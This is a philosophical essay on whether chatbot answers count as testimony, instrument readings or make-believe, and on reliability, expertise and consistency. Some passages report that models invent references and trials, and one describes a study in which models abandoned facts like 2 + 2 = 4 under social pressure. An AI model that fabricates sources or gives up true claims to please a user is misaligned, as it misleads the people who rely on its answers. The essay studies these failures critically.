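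He submitted the paper in November 2023, and parts of it describe the chatbots of that year. For example, he objected to using them for literature reviews because genuine citation means looking things up in a library's records. Systems with retrieval now do look things up, so this objection has lost much of its force against them, although they can still misreport what they find. The claim that a chatbot has only words to go on has also dated. A model that can run a program, or submit a proof to Lean, gets back a result that does not depend on what people usually say. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, go as far as to describe language models as increasingly functioning as "epistemic agents", which pursue epistemic goals autonomously and shape what people in general know. (They work at Google, which sells such models.)

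The chatbots of 2023 were trained mainly to continue text and then to produce answers that human raters liked. Developers now also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This may not make a model care about anything, but part of its training now depends on whether its answers are correct. Much of medicine, history and law has no such automatic check, so a chatbot may be more indifferent to truth when it answers a question about a court case than when it solves an equation.

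The point about quotation applies better to current models. A model generates a quotation by the same process as every other sentence, even when the source is in its input, and the surrounding conversation can still distort the quotation.

### Could a bullshit machine be reliable?

Mizrahi argues against Hauswald that if models are bullshit machines, they are not authorities (Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, volume 14, issue 9). Hauswald's definition requires an authority's outputs to be reliable signs of the truth, and Mizrahi argues that bullshit cannot be such a sign. A model would therefore not deserve the epistemic respect that people owe to an authority.

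A speaker can be indifferent to the truth and still be reliable, because indifference concerns how a statement comes about, while reliability concerns how often statements of that sort are true. A press officer at a weather service might not care whether it will rain and might read out whatever the forecasters give him. He is probably bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, yet people who take an umbrella on his word are right to do so. Most human bullshitters are unreliable because nothing keeps their words in line with the facts, but the forecasters do that for the press officer. Whether a model's training and tools do it for the model varies by subject, and calling the model a bullshitter doesn't help anyone find out on which subjects they do.

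The best-known paper on the topic, *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) by Hicks and colleagues, distinguishes two senses of "bullshitter" and argues that models clearly qualify in at least one. In the weaker sense, a speaker is indifferent to the truth. In the stronger sense, he also tries to mislead his audience about his aims. It is easy to show that a machine is a bullshitter in the weaker sense, but that sense is so broad that it also covers a talking thermometer.

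Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes setting Frankfurt's account aside and judging models by the quality of their output. This would let people test the charge that a model produces bullshit. However, "bullshit" would then just mean bad output, so critics could no longer use it to explain why a model's output must be bad.

### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that even "bullshitter" may be too charitable. A human bullshitter knows that truth ought to govern what people assert, which is partly why others blame him. Almotahari doubts that models understand this, and he argues that they cannot make assertions.

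He starts from Paul Grice's idea that a conversation is a joint activity to which each person contributes what its purpose requires. A good answer to a question is informative, true, relevant and clear. To give one, a speaker has to take account of what the other person is trying to find out, and let that guide what she says. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect. It need not involve admiration. A boxer who respects his opponent's left hook simply lets it affect what he does. The argument then runs as follows:

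1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert anything.

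The unusual step is his defence of the claim that models cannot have discursive respect. Instead of looking inside the models, Almotahari asks how people ought to treat them. In a joint project, respect calls for respect in return, because a partner who takes the benefit and gives nothing back is free riding. Someone who walks away while a friend is in the middle of a sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology. Someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. He concludes that the chatbot had no respect for her in the first place, because otherwise she would have had to return it. (Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog, although they know perfectly well that it isn't a dog.)

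Almotahari anticipates the objection that models have "quasi-respect", a state that plays the same role in conversation as respect but without the human associations. He replies that any state that played this role would create the same obligation to reciprocate, and that there is no such obligation.

But the argument conflates the disposition to get things right for the hearer with the capacity to be wronged. Almotahari suggests that speakers are owed respect because disrespect can hurt them, for instance by making them feel small, and that present-day models cannot suffer this kind of harm. If that is why a user may close the tab, she may close it however well the system was working out what she needed to know. The missing obligation is then evidence that she cannot wrong the model, not that the model lacks the disposition a hearer relies on when she believes an answer. Almotahari could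 insist that respect, properly speaking, includes the moral standing to be wronged. That may be so, but then it is less clear why knowledge should depend on respect.

Almotahari's treatment of small children raises a similar doubt. He accepts that very young children cannot speak cooperatively in Grice's sense, and so do not make assertions in his technical sense, though they can pass on knowledge in some other way. A father whose three-year-old tells him that the cat is in the garden can learn where the cat is. If models, like the child, fail to make assertions only in this technical sense, the person asking hasn't obviously lost much. Almotahari can accept this, since he allows that a very accurate model might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as macaques do with their calls. He claims only that this differs from one person giving another her word.

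He also questions whether models understand language. Following Michael Dummett, he holds that a person who can sort final chess positions into wins and losses does not fully understand winning unless she also knows that players aim to win and how to choose her moves accordingly. Similarly, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true involves knowing how to assert true sentences and avoid false ones for the hearer's sake. If models cannot do this, it is hard to see how they could know what a sentence means.

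People can know how to do something they are unable to do. A violinist with an injured hand, for example, still knows how to play the Kreutzer Sonata. Almotahari replies that an injury is an obstacle someone could remove, whereas a model would need to gain something it has never had, a vulnerability that would make people owe it respect. So the doubt about meaning is only as strong as the same link between moral standing and getting things right. He presents the doubt as a challenge to defenders of models and does not claim that they can't meet it.

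### Expertise and understanding

Whether a system can assert anything is a separate matter from whether it is an expert, since a brilliant cardiologist who never speaks is still an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine oppose the idea that a very accurate AI system has expertise, and that people are therefore obliged to rely on its predictions. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower:

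1. An expert must stand in a certain relation to understanding, and must exercise intellectual abilities.
2. AI systems do not stand in that relation or exercise those abilities.
3. So AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions are.

The distinction between accuracy and understanding clearly has some merit. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam will be accurate until the questions change. A doctor who understands why a diet lowers blood pressure can often tell which patients it will not help.

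The natural reply is that these differences show up in performance. Examiners can ask a model to explain a result, answer an altered version of the question or find the flaw in an argument. If it did all this well on unfamiliar problems, it would be hard to keep treating it like the student who memorised the answers. A model that proved a new theorem in a form Lean could check would even seem to meet Croce's requirement that an expert be able to advance the discipline.

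A defender of the argument could answer, and many virtue epistemologists would agree, that the relevant abilities must belong to an agent who seeks the truth and deserves credit for finding it. But this requirement concerns what the model deserves more than what a patient should believe. A patient who learned that her very accurate adviser deserved no credit would have no new reason to doubt the advice.

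According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine conclude that AI systems, including language models, can hold only a weak authority in certain contexts. An earlier version of *Experts or Authorities?* predicted that AI systems would come to hold this authority, citing recent progress in language models.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes a similar position. It denies that AI systems have expertise, judgement or responsibility, but allows that one can be a legitimate authority for a particular task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. This condition works well for rewording an email, where the user can check whether the result says what she meant. It works less well for advice about potassium, because knowing where a model goes wrong requires some of the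 medical knowledge she hoped to get from it.

Expertise may still be possible when a person and a system work together. Ferrario and colleagues use the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. They argue that someone who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. A cardiologist who knows when to doubt a model's answers might well form such a hybrid, but the woman with raised blood pressure probably could not, at least on the subject of blood pressure. The people who most need an expert would therefore be the least able to form one with a chatbot, though a doctor could use the chatbot on their behalf.

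Mizrahi also argues, against Hauswald, that an authority worthy of epistemic respect must be able to take responsibility for what it says and be open to others holding it to account. Mizrahi concludes that language models are not such authorities because they can do neither. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the related conclusion that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Hauswald's definition does not require responsibility, and his example of the tide table shows why he might resist adding that requirement. Sailors are wise to use the table even though it cannot answer for its errors. But the office that publishes it can answer for them, so the example does not settle whether someone has to be responsible.

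### Instruments and experts

A simpler version of the sceptical view is that a model is an instrument, like a tide table or a thermometer, and therefore not an expert. Majszak and Sartori argue that Boisseau's (2026) objections to comparing AI with human experts fail. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, one that could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

When two thermometers give different readings, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody asks them for reasons. But two cardiologists who disagree may both be competent, and a patient can learn a lot by listening to them argue.

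A language model can be both tested and questioned. Researchers can ask it a thousand questions with known answers, then repeat the test with slightly different wording, which is more testing than any cardiologist would accept. A user can also ask the model for its reasons or show it a doctor's opinion. If the model objects to that opinion, she can judge the objection on its merits.

Majszak and Sartori therefore seem right that the categories can overlap, at least in how people can use a model. This means that being an instrument isn't enough to rule out a model's being an expert, though it doesn't establish that any model has an expert's knowledge or skill.

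### Learning from a model without trusting it

If the sceptics are right, a reader can still learn from a language model, but her belief will be instrument-based and she will need evidence that the instrument works. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen finds this uncomfortable in science. She argues that scientists can rely on AI applications but not trust them, because the applications cannot take responsibility, and that this reliance is blind because their inner workings are opaque.

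*Of Opaque Oracles* gives AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Its inner workings are also opaque, but according to the paper, relying on it does not require trust. Biologists don't need to know how the program reached its predictions to compare them with structures measured in laboratories.

Magnus ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain why they do. Being usually right is not quite enough because, as Magnus points out, a chatbot's accuracy can depend even on the wording of the question.

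A thermometer is much easier to check than a language model. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 degrees and at 40 is very unlikely to be far out at 30. Questions don't line up along a scale like this. A question about salt and one about beetroot juice seem similar, but a model may have learned about salt from hundreds of trials and about beetroot juice from a single small one.

The woman with raised blood pressure would therefore want evidence about questions like hers. A useful test would ask the current version of her chatbot, with web search on if she uses it, about diet and blood pressure in the words that patients use, and doctors would mark the answers. If the chatbot got all of 300 randomly chosen questions right, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than about one in a hundred such questions wrong. This would be a good reason to believe what it tells her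 about salt, but a much weaker reason to believe what it tells her about potassium if she takes a drug that makes the body retain it, unless the test had included patients who take that drug.

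## Views between testimony and instrument reading

Several philosophers conclude that a belief formed from a chatbot's answer is based on neither testimony nor an instrument reading, and they have proposed other descriptions. Someone who reads a thermometer has to turn a number into a belief about the weather. The woman with raised blood pressure didn't have to do this, because her chatbot gave her full English sentences with citations. Calling her belief instrument-based leaves out this difference. But if, as the sceptics hold, a model has no beliefs and cannot assert anything, then her belief about salt isn't based on testimony either.

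### A category of its own

Freiman and Miller start from cases that most philosophers have dismissed. Elizabeth Fricker (not the Miranda Fricker of the earlier sections) calls automated station announcements "fake testimony". Yet she grants that a traveller who learns that a machine made the announcement has no less reason to believe it. Freiman and Miller call such cases quasi-testimony, a term that doesn't imply the device is the same sort of thing as a person.

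They list four differences between a device's statements and human testimony. A device's statements are never playful or imaginative. It follows a script and cannot easily change the subject. Its errors are unlike human errors, since a tiny slip in the input can cause a huge mistake in the output. And a person who testifies has moral worth, which a device lacks. The first two differences have become less applicable since 2020, because a chatbot can now write a limerick and switch topics easily. The difference in errors still matters, especially for citations. A doctor who misremembers a reference will typically get the year or the journal wrong. A model may produce a complete reference to a trial that never took place, so a reader who checks for signs of human carelessness won't find any.

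Freiman later proposed the more precise notion of AI-testimony, which has three conditions. First, the output has to state a claim or allow someone to infer one. Second, an AI has to generate the claim and an automatic process has to deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Third, the output has to strike the reader much as a person's words would, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator that tells a bystander where to stick the pads fails the second condition, because someone wrote the sentence in advance. A phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother also fails it, because the brother came up with the words, which makes the message ordinary human testimony delivered through a device.

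A cited answer can fall on both sides of that line. Suppose the chatbot copies a sentence word for word from the potassium paper. The researchers thought of that sentence, so the woman has their testimony. When the chatbot instead paraphrases the finding and leaves out that all the participants were young male athletes, she has only AI-testimony about the paper. This suggests that she should look for the researchers' own sentence and believe that. (Quotation marks in the answer don't settle the matter, because the model generates the quotation too.)

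Freiman's formal definition is less helpful. Under it, a person has knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets the three conditions and the claim is true. Taken literally, this is far too permissive, because the woman would know that eating less salt lowers blood pressure just because the sentence is true, even though the trial behind it is invented. Freiman presumably wants to define a kind of source and leave it to a theory of justification to explain when such a source is good enough, which is what the woman needed to find out.

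Bell makes a similar complaint about new concepts in general. If two chatbots disagree about potassium, the woman wants to know which to believe, and labelling both answers "AI-testimony" doesn't help her decide. A new definition can also exclude cases it should cover. In one of his examples, a student asks several chatbots for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor can tell that a chatbot wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The definition might exclude this essay because a human, the student who chose it, arguably took a direct part in delivering it. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony but argues that the halfway notion of quasi-testimony is unnecessary.

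### Reading an answer as a sign

In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) focuses on how the reader treats a chatbot's output rather than on what the chatbot is. A reader treats the chatbot as a testifier when they believe exactly what it states, and as an instrument when they use its statement as evidence for a different claim. People can also treat each other as instruments. For example, if a man who sees all colours reversed calls the sky yellow, a researcher who knows about his eyesight can infer that the sky is blue.

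This also helps with a difficulty about instruments. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable. Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so on a strict reading of Sosa's condition, nobody could justifiably believe a clock. Even standard time comes from a weighted average of atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. Iizuka replies that people interpret what they see. Someone who glances at a clock showing 1:55:06 believes that it is about five to two, and someone who keeps her clock ten minutes fast subtracts the ten minutes.

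On this view an instrument has to be stable: its readings must vary with the facts in a constant way. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is usable, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is not. The user also needs good grounds for thinking the instrument is stable, and a reliable way of forming a belief from the reading. It no longer matters that chatbots produce sentences and thermometers don't, because the user herself supplies the claim she comes to believe.

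Iizuka gives an example from translating philosophy into Japanese. ChatGPT tended to translate "defeat", a technical term in epistemology, as an everyday word for losing. A user who had noticed this tendency could substitute the correct term.

The woman could treat the beetroot sentence this way. If she knows that her chatbot tends to report small studies as settled fact, she can take the promised eight-point drop as a sign that some study found a drop of about that size. She would then believe roughly what a careful doctor would have written. The method fails with the potassium sentence, because she couldn't infer from the chatbot's general habits that the participants were athletes. It also depends on those habits staying the same, and companies keep replacing the models. Still, Iizuka points out that a chatbot's quirks are easier to learn than a person's. Users can repeat a question with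 small changes without being rude, and millions of them can share what they find.

A reader who takes answers at face value can also filter them, believing some and ignoring the rest. Iizuka works out what this could achieve. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the reader judges a given statement correctly, whether it is true or false. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is then

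*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 60 per cent and *b* is 90 per cent, then out of 100 statements she accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. About 93 per cent of the statements she accepts are true, even though the source is mediocre.

But this example relies almost entirely on the reader's own skill. Someone who can tell true from false nine times out of ten hardly needs to take the chatbot's word for anything, and is using it as a source of suggestions. If the woman could only guess, she would accept 30 true statements and 20 false ones, and 60 per cent of her beliefs would be true, just as if she had believed everything. Iizuka doesn't claim that readers have this skill, and leaves that question to experiments. Citations may make the skill harder to acquire. If the woman accepts any sentence that has a reference, she will accept her whole answer, because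 every sentence in it has one.

### Treating a chatbot as if it were a person

Bell proposes reasoning about a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, then checking whether the conclusion carries over, instead of inventing concepts. He takes his test from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The human and the machine must share some observable features, and those features must give rise to the property of interest in the human. There must also be no known difference between the two that would break this connection.

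Goldman advised laypeople choosing between two experts to consider the experts' track records, how far other experts agree with them, and signs of bias. These all bear on how likely a source is to be right, and none requires the source to have beliefs, so the same advice should work for choosing between two chatbots.

A patient can't read a chatbot's citation in the ordinary way, because what a patient can infer from a doctor's citation depends on how doctors come to cite things, and a chatbot may attach its citation quite differently. Bell would then compare the chatbot to a different kind of human. For example, he compares an AI that speaks to patients in a flat tone to a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. For the sentence about vegetables and saturated fat, the right comparison might be a doctor who dictates advice from memory and has an assistant find a paper for each sentence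 afterwards. A patient who knew this would judge the advice by the doctor's record and wouldn't believe it any more firmly because of the footnotes.

That seems the right response to the vegetable sentence. However, the woman has to know how her chatbot produces citations before she can choose the right human to compare it with. Bell accepts that his method can help only indirectly with questions about how a system is built, such as whether it uses retrieval.

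His main illustration is Amber Ross's work on when to defer to an opaque AI system, which adapts the philosopher John Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. Hardwig's conditions allow a layperson to defer only if she cannot do the expert's reasoning herself and cannot assess the evidence. In the case of the potassium paper, the woman may be unable to judge the design of a randomised trial, but she can see that she is not a male athlete under twenty. She doesn't meet Hardwig's conditions on that point, so she has no reason to defer.

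Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also thinks that people treat chatbots as speakers, but as make-believe. On the leading theories, words get their meaning from causal links to things in the world, from speakers' intentions, or from conventions that speakers follow. Mallory argues that a chatbot's output meets none of these requirements, so it is literally meaningless. Yet people understand it and learn from it. Either they are deluded about what chatbots are, or they are playing a game in which a fictional character speaks to them.

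The standard example of delusion is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist. She had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room, which alarmed him. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and just didn't want a colleague watching her type about her private life.

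Make-believe can also teach people facts. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, and learns where a real town is. Mallory makes a similar point about a pocket calculator. It understands nothing about numbers, but its user pretends that it is answering her question. She can rely on the answer because the marks on the screen correspond systematically to the results of arithmetic. A Ouija board supports the same pretence, but its answers have no such correspondence with the facts. The woman should therefore play along to understand her chatbot's answer, then ask what connects each part of it to the world before she acts on it.

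Her answer is something like a historical novel. The potassium paper is real, like Baker Street, but the trial by Halvorsen and Pike is invented, like Sherlock Holmes. They look alike on the page. Mallory doesn't offer a general way to tell them apart, and leaves that to the study of particular systems.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses the view of Ruyant, who also treats chatbot output as a prop in a game of make-believe. For Ruyant, a language model represents appropriate writing, not the world. This fits the invented trial well, since a reference is appropriate in a medical answer whether or not the trial took place. But Ruyant makes this claim only to the extent that the system is trained without direct input from the world. He also grants that generated text can become news or scientific prose once people take it up. If the woman's doctor checked the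 answer and gave it to her as advice, she would have no reason to treat it as fiction.

One objection is that a woman who is about to change what she eats doesn't seem to be pretending. Mallory can reply that the woman only make-believes that somebody is talking to her, and really believes what she has learned about salt, as with Crotone. A better objection is that delusion and make-believe aren't the only options, because an English sentence about salt may mean the same thing whatever produced it. Reynolds mentions Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that the history of a model's words can be enough to make them refer to things. If so, the woman can understand the sentence without pretending anything.

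### What a model inherits from human testimony

Reynolds asks how a model's errors could come to light, and doesn't dispute that its words may have meaning. Human writing contains many results of looking, measuring, arguing and correcting mistakes. A model trained on that writing inherits some of these products of testimony, but not the standing of a testifier, because no speaker takes responsibility when it produces a new answer.

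He distinguishes two ways the facts can constrain an answer. The constraint is inherited if people corrected earlier texts against the facts and the effects of those corrections survived training. It is live if a new discovery could still change what the system produces. He calls both "answerability", meaning the correction of errors rather than blame. Learning from human text isn't enough for inherited constraint, because a model could be trained on propaganda, which its writers corrected to make it more persuasive rather than to match the facts.

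Reynolds predicts that training will preserve widely repeated patterns better than particular records. If so, a model without search will do well on subjects with a large and stable literature but will invent details that a reader could use to check it, such as quotations and lists of authors. The salt sentence fits this prediction. Its advice may be sound because many researchers have tested and corrected it, even though the reference is fictitious.

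On Reynolds's account, the woman shouldn't necessarily drop the claim when she discovers that the trial doesn't exist, though she probably would. An invented reference is weak evidence against a claim that a model could have learned from thousands of texts, but much stronger evidence against an obscure claim, which probably had little support besides the missing source. To use this advice, though, she has to know which kind of claim she is reading.

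Search gives a system live access to records, but only if what it finds can affect the answer. Reynolds calls a search "decorative" when its results can't do this. The vegetable sentence is an example, since it would have stayed the same if the search had found a trial with the opposite result.

On his account, a system that corrects a new error must have access to the relevant facts and detect that they conflict with its answer, using a check that doesn't repeat the original mistake. The conflict must be specific enough to guide a response, and the system must then improve the answer. The beetroot sentence fails the detection condition because the model received the paper, but nothing in the system detected how weak the study was.

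Reynolds also proposes an experiment in which researchers would give a system a search tool, a measurement tool or both, and ask it two kinds of medical question. Some would have answers in published guidelines, and others would depend on a patient's current condition. His theory predicts that search will help mainly with the guideline questions and measurement mainly with the others. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. He reports no results from real systems, but the distinction is sensible enough to use already, because a system can look up what doctors recommend about potassium but not how much is in this woman's blood.

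Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, focuses more on whether anyone understands the reasons for a belief. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that usually produces truths, whether or not the believer knows why. It has reflective justification if the believer has access to the reasons that support it. For example, someone who accepts on mathematicians' word that some infinities are larger than others can have reliabilist justification, and she gains reflective justification if she follows the proof. Hila argues that a model can reliably transmit truths that people have already established, but has no access to why they are true.

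A society needs both kinds of justification. Structural engineers may learn a safety standard as a rule, but they can also examine the reasons for it and revise it when new evidence appears. A commuter crossing a bridge relies on the engineers to have applied the standard. Since Hila expects people to apply the highest standards of reasoning in their own professional fields, readers of the same cited answer can have different duties. The woman may rely on her chatbot if she has evaluated its reliability, but her doctor has a professional duty to understand the evidence and should read the beetroot paper.

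Hila worries that people will stop doing their part because the machines are usually right. Suppose the doctor copies the beetroot sentence from a chatbot into a leaflet. The patient trusts the leaflet because she assumes a doctor has considered the evidence, but nobody has thought about the eleven volunteers.

The claim that models only pass on what people have already justified is too strong. When a model writes a new proof and Lean accepts it, nobody has worked out the reasons beforehand. Hila could still insist that people must follow the proof to have reflective knowledge of the theorem. That may be so, but it is a requirement on readers, and it gives the woman no reason to reject a good explanation of how salt affects blood pressure just because a model wrote it.

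### Whether the differences are only verbal

These philosophers can all agree that the woman may learn something from her chatbot, that it isn't a person, and that it matters how often it is right. Their disagreement may be only about how to use the word "testimony". One way to check is to restate their views without the words "testimony", "instrument" and "fiction" and see whether they still disagree.

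Some of the differences between these views have no practical effect. An airline passenger should go to the new gate whether the announcement was testimony, quasi-testimony or neither. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about food would not eat differently after learning that its sentences are fictionally rather than literally meaningful, as long as their connection to the facts was the same.

In other cases the advice differs. After the woman discovers that the salt trial doesn't exist, she has to decide whether to trust the other three sentences. If a human adviser had invented a trial, she would be right to doubt everything else he had told her, since he was either dishonest or reckless. Bell's default implies that she should doubt the chatbot's other sentences too, because it treats the chatbot as a human testifier unless a relevant difference is obvious at the outset. On Reynolds's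 account, the invention may show only that the model retained the general pattern of medical references and not the particular record. It would then cast little doubt on a sentence that the model drew from a retrieved paper. Bell could adjust his comparison to reach the same conclusion, but only after learning why the reference was wrong.

They also differ over the beetroot sentence. A reader who filters either believes in the eight-point drop or ignores it. Iizuka's other kind of reader, who treats the sentence as a sign, concludes only that some study reported such a drop. Hila would require her doctor to look at the study even if the chatbot had an excellent record, but someone who cared only about reliability might think this a waste of the doctor's time.

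The sharpest disagreement is about responsibility. Suppose two chatbots run on the same model and score equally well on the same tests, but a hospital takes responsibility for the answers of one, while the company that runs the other disclaims responsibility for anything it produces. According to Sparrow et al., only the hospital's chatbot can justify the woman's belief about salt. Iizuka considers the two equally good if they are equally stable and reliable. Reynolds would prefer the hospital's chatbot only if the hospital also found and corrected the chatbot's mistakes in time to make a difference to her.

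## Does an expert need a consistent worldview?

On Iizuka's account, a chatbot is usable if its output varies with the facts in a constant way. People usually expect more from an expert. A cardiologist's answers about salt, kidneys and blood pressure drugs should fit together, because she draws them from one understanding of how the body works. Here, a source has a consistent worldview if it gives compatible answers across topics, wordings and conversations, and does not drop them just because someone objects. Language models often lack this consistency, so it matters whether an expert needs it.

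### What a worldview is good for

When beliefs are connected, a conflict between them can reveal an error. Suppose the woman with raised blood pressure asks her chatbot three questions on three different days. It tells her that she should cut down on salt, that soy sauce is very salty, and that she can use as much soy sauce as she likes. Even without a medical textbook, she can see that these answers cannot all be right. A doctor who came to believe the last one would probably notice the conflict and drop it. But somebody has to compare the answers to notice the conflict, and a chatbot that handles each question in a separate conversation may never process all three together.

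When a source is consistent, a hearer can also use the answers she has checked to judge the ones she hasn't. If a doctor correctly explains why one drug raises potassium, he probably understands the kidney well enough to be right about a similar drug.

Finally, consistency gives people a definite view to dispute. A pharmacist who thinks a doctor is wrong about a drug can tell her so, and they can look for where they differ. If a chatbot recommends the drug in one conversation and warns against it in the next, it has no single view of the drug for the pharmacist to refute.

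In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for something like the centre of a worldview in language models. They draw on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. A belief is central if giving it up would force changes to many others. People may be certain of beliefs that aren't central, such as what they had for breakfast. The belief that the Moon landings happened is central because denying it means rejecting much of the historical record and the institutions that produced it. People normally keep their central beliefs even when they can't answer a clever argument against them.

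The researchers chose five well-established facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, and searched for conversations that would make a model abandon them. They used social pressure and general scepticism, but offered no evidence against the facts themselves. In some conversations, a model agreed that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, and then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The researchers compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer, but some attacks still worked.

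The study searched for conversations that make a model give way, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would happen to have one. It also counted a model as giving way if it only suspended judgement. A model that a determined sceptic can talk out of arithmetic might still give good advice about diet. But the result does suggest that these facts don't constrain a model's other answers the way they constrain most people's thinking.

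### Whether reliability is enough

Goldman's definition of an expert does not mention consistency. An expert needs many true beliefs, few false ones and the skill to apply them, and she can have all this while some of her beliefs clash. In fact, a sensible expert's beliefs almost certainly do. A careful historian believes every sentence in her new book, because she has checked each one. She also knows that every long book contains mistakes, so she believes that at least one of her sentences is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet it's hard to say which she should give up. (Philosophers call this the preface paradox.)

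Human experts also contradict themselves without good reason. Jacomy and Borra (2024) point out in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* that researchers often need several experts to sort the same data repeatedly, because people's classifications vary. A fair comparison with a chatbot would involve asking doctors the same medical questions twice, weeks apart and in different words.

Two models can be equally accurate without being equally consistent. In an invented example, both answer yes-or-no questions and are right 80 per cent of the time. The steady model always gives the same answer to the same question. The erratic model has an 80 per cent chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked, regardless of its previous answers.

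If the woman asks the steady model a question five times, she gets the same answer five times. Its wrong answers look exactly like its right ones, so repetition never reveals them. If she asks the erratic model five times and goes with the majority, her chance of being right is

0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

The inconsistent model has become a 94 per cent source, while the consistent one is still at 80. The way the five answers split also tells her how far to trust the result:

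| Split | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80% |

So neither consistency nor accuracy guarantees the other. Someone who asks the erratic model the same question twice will get conflicting answers 32 per cent of the time, but each answer is as likely to be right as the steady model's.

A steady model still has advantages over an erratic one. A doctor who finds one of its mistakes can warn her patients about it, because the model will repeat it. Testers who put 300 questions to the steady model learn which ones it will keep getting right, whereas with the erratic model they learn only how often it is right. Two patients who ask the steady model the same question also get the same advice. But steadiness doesn't amount to a worldview, since the model's answers could consistently include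 both that soy sauce is very salty and that someone avoiding salt can have as much of it as she likes.

Real models lie between these two. In an early measurement, Jacomy and Borra asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 slightly different wordings per person and settings that minimised random variation. The July 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4 per cent of the time. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time. But Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave the same answer to all 32 wordings for 20 people and was right about only one of them.

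Jacomy and Borra argue that when an inconsistent model gives a right answer, it is right by luck, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. Wilma was in the same position when Fred's made-up story happened to be true. Their argument seems right about a single answer on a little-known singer's birthday, when the date changes with the wording of the question. But it seems wrong about someone who asks the model five times and takes the majority answer, because she no longer depends on one lucky answer. Only her procedure as a whole has to be reliable, and she can build a fairly reliable one from an inconsistent source.

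Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy, though how useful depends heavily on the subject. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested 16 models on six sets of questions, putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measuring how far the answers shifted over 30 tries. On arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 82 per cent on short factual questions but only 60 per cent on high-school statistics. The models were consistently wrong on a cluster of the statistics questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions. Asking the models how confident they were distinguished right answers from wrong ones little or no better than chance on all six sets.

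### Five kinds of consistency

A model's answers may be inconsistent within a conversation, or they may change when a question is reworded, a user objects, someone assigns the model a role, or its developer updates it. Each kind of inconsistency affects the person asking differently.

Rewording a question is the closest real counterpart to asking it five times. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each question, filtered out versions that changed its meaning, and put all the remaining versions to 13 models on settings that removed random variation. Answers were marked correct, incorrect or not attempted. On 21 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set that tests for common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's mark changed with the wording. (OpenAI has since released much stronger models.) Overall scores can hide this inconsistency completely.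 Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, scored 16.9 per cent both on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings, but the two methods gave different marks on 23 per cent of the questions.

GPT-4.1 was right on 73.7 per cent of the wordings on average. If its errors had been like the erratic model's, a majority vote of five answers would have been right about 88 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 75.1 per cent. Most of its errors were therefore of the steady kind, and the woman would gain little by rewording her question and counting the answers. Conflicting answers would warn her that something was wrong, but agreement would be much weaker evidence of a right answer than the table suggests.

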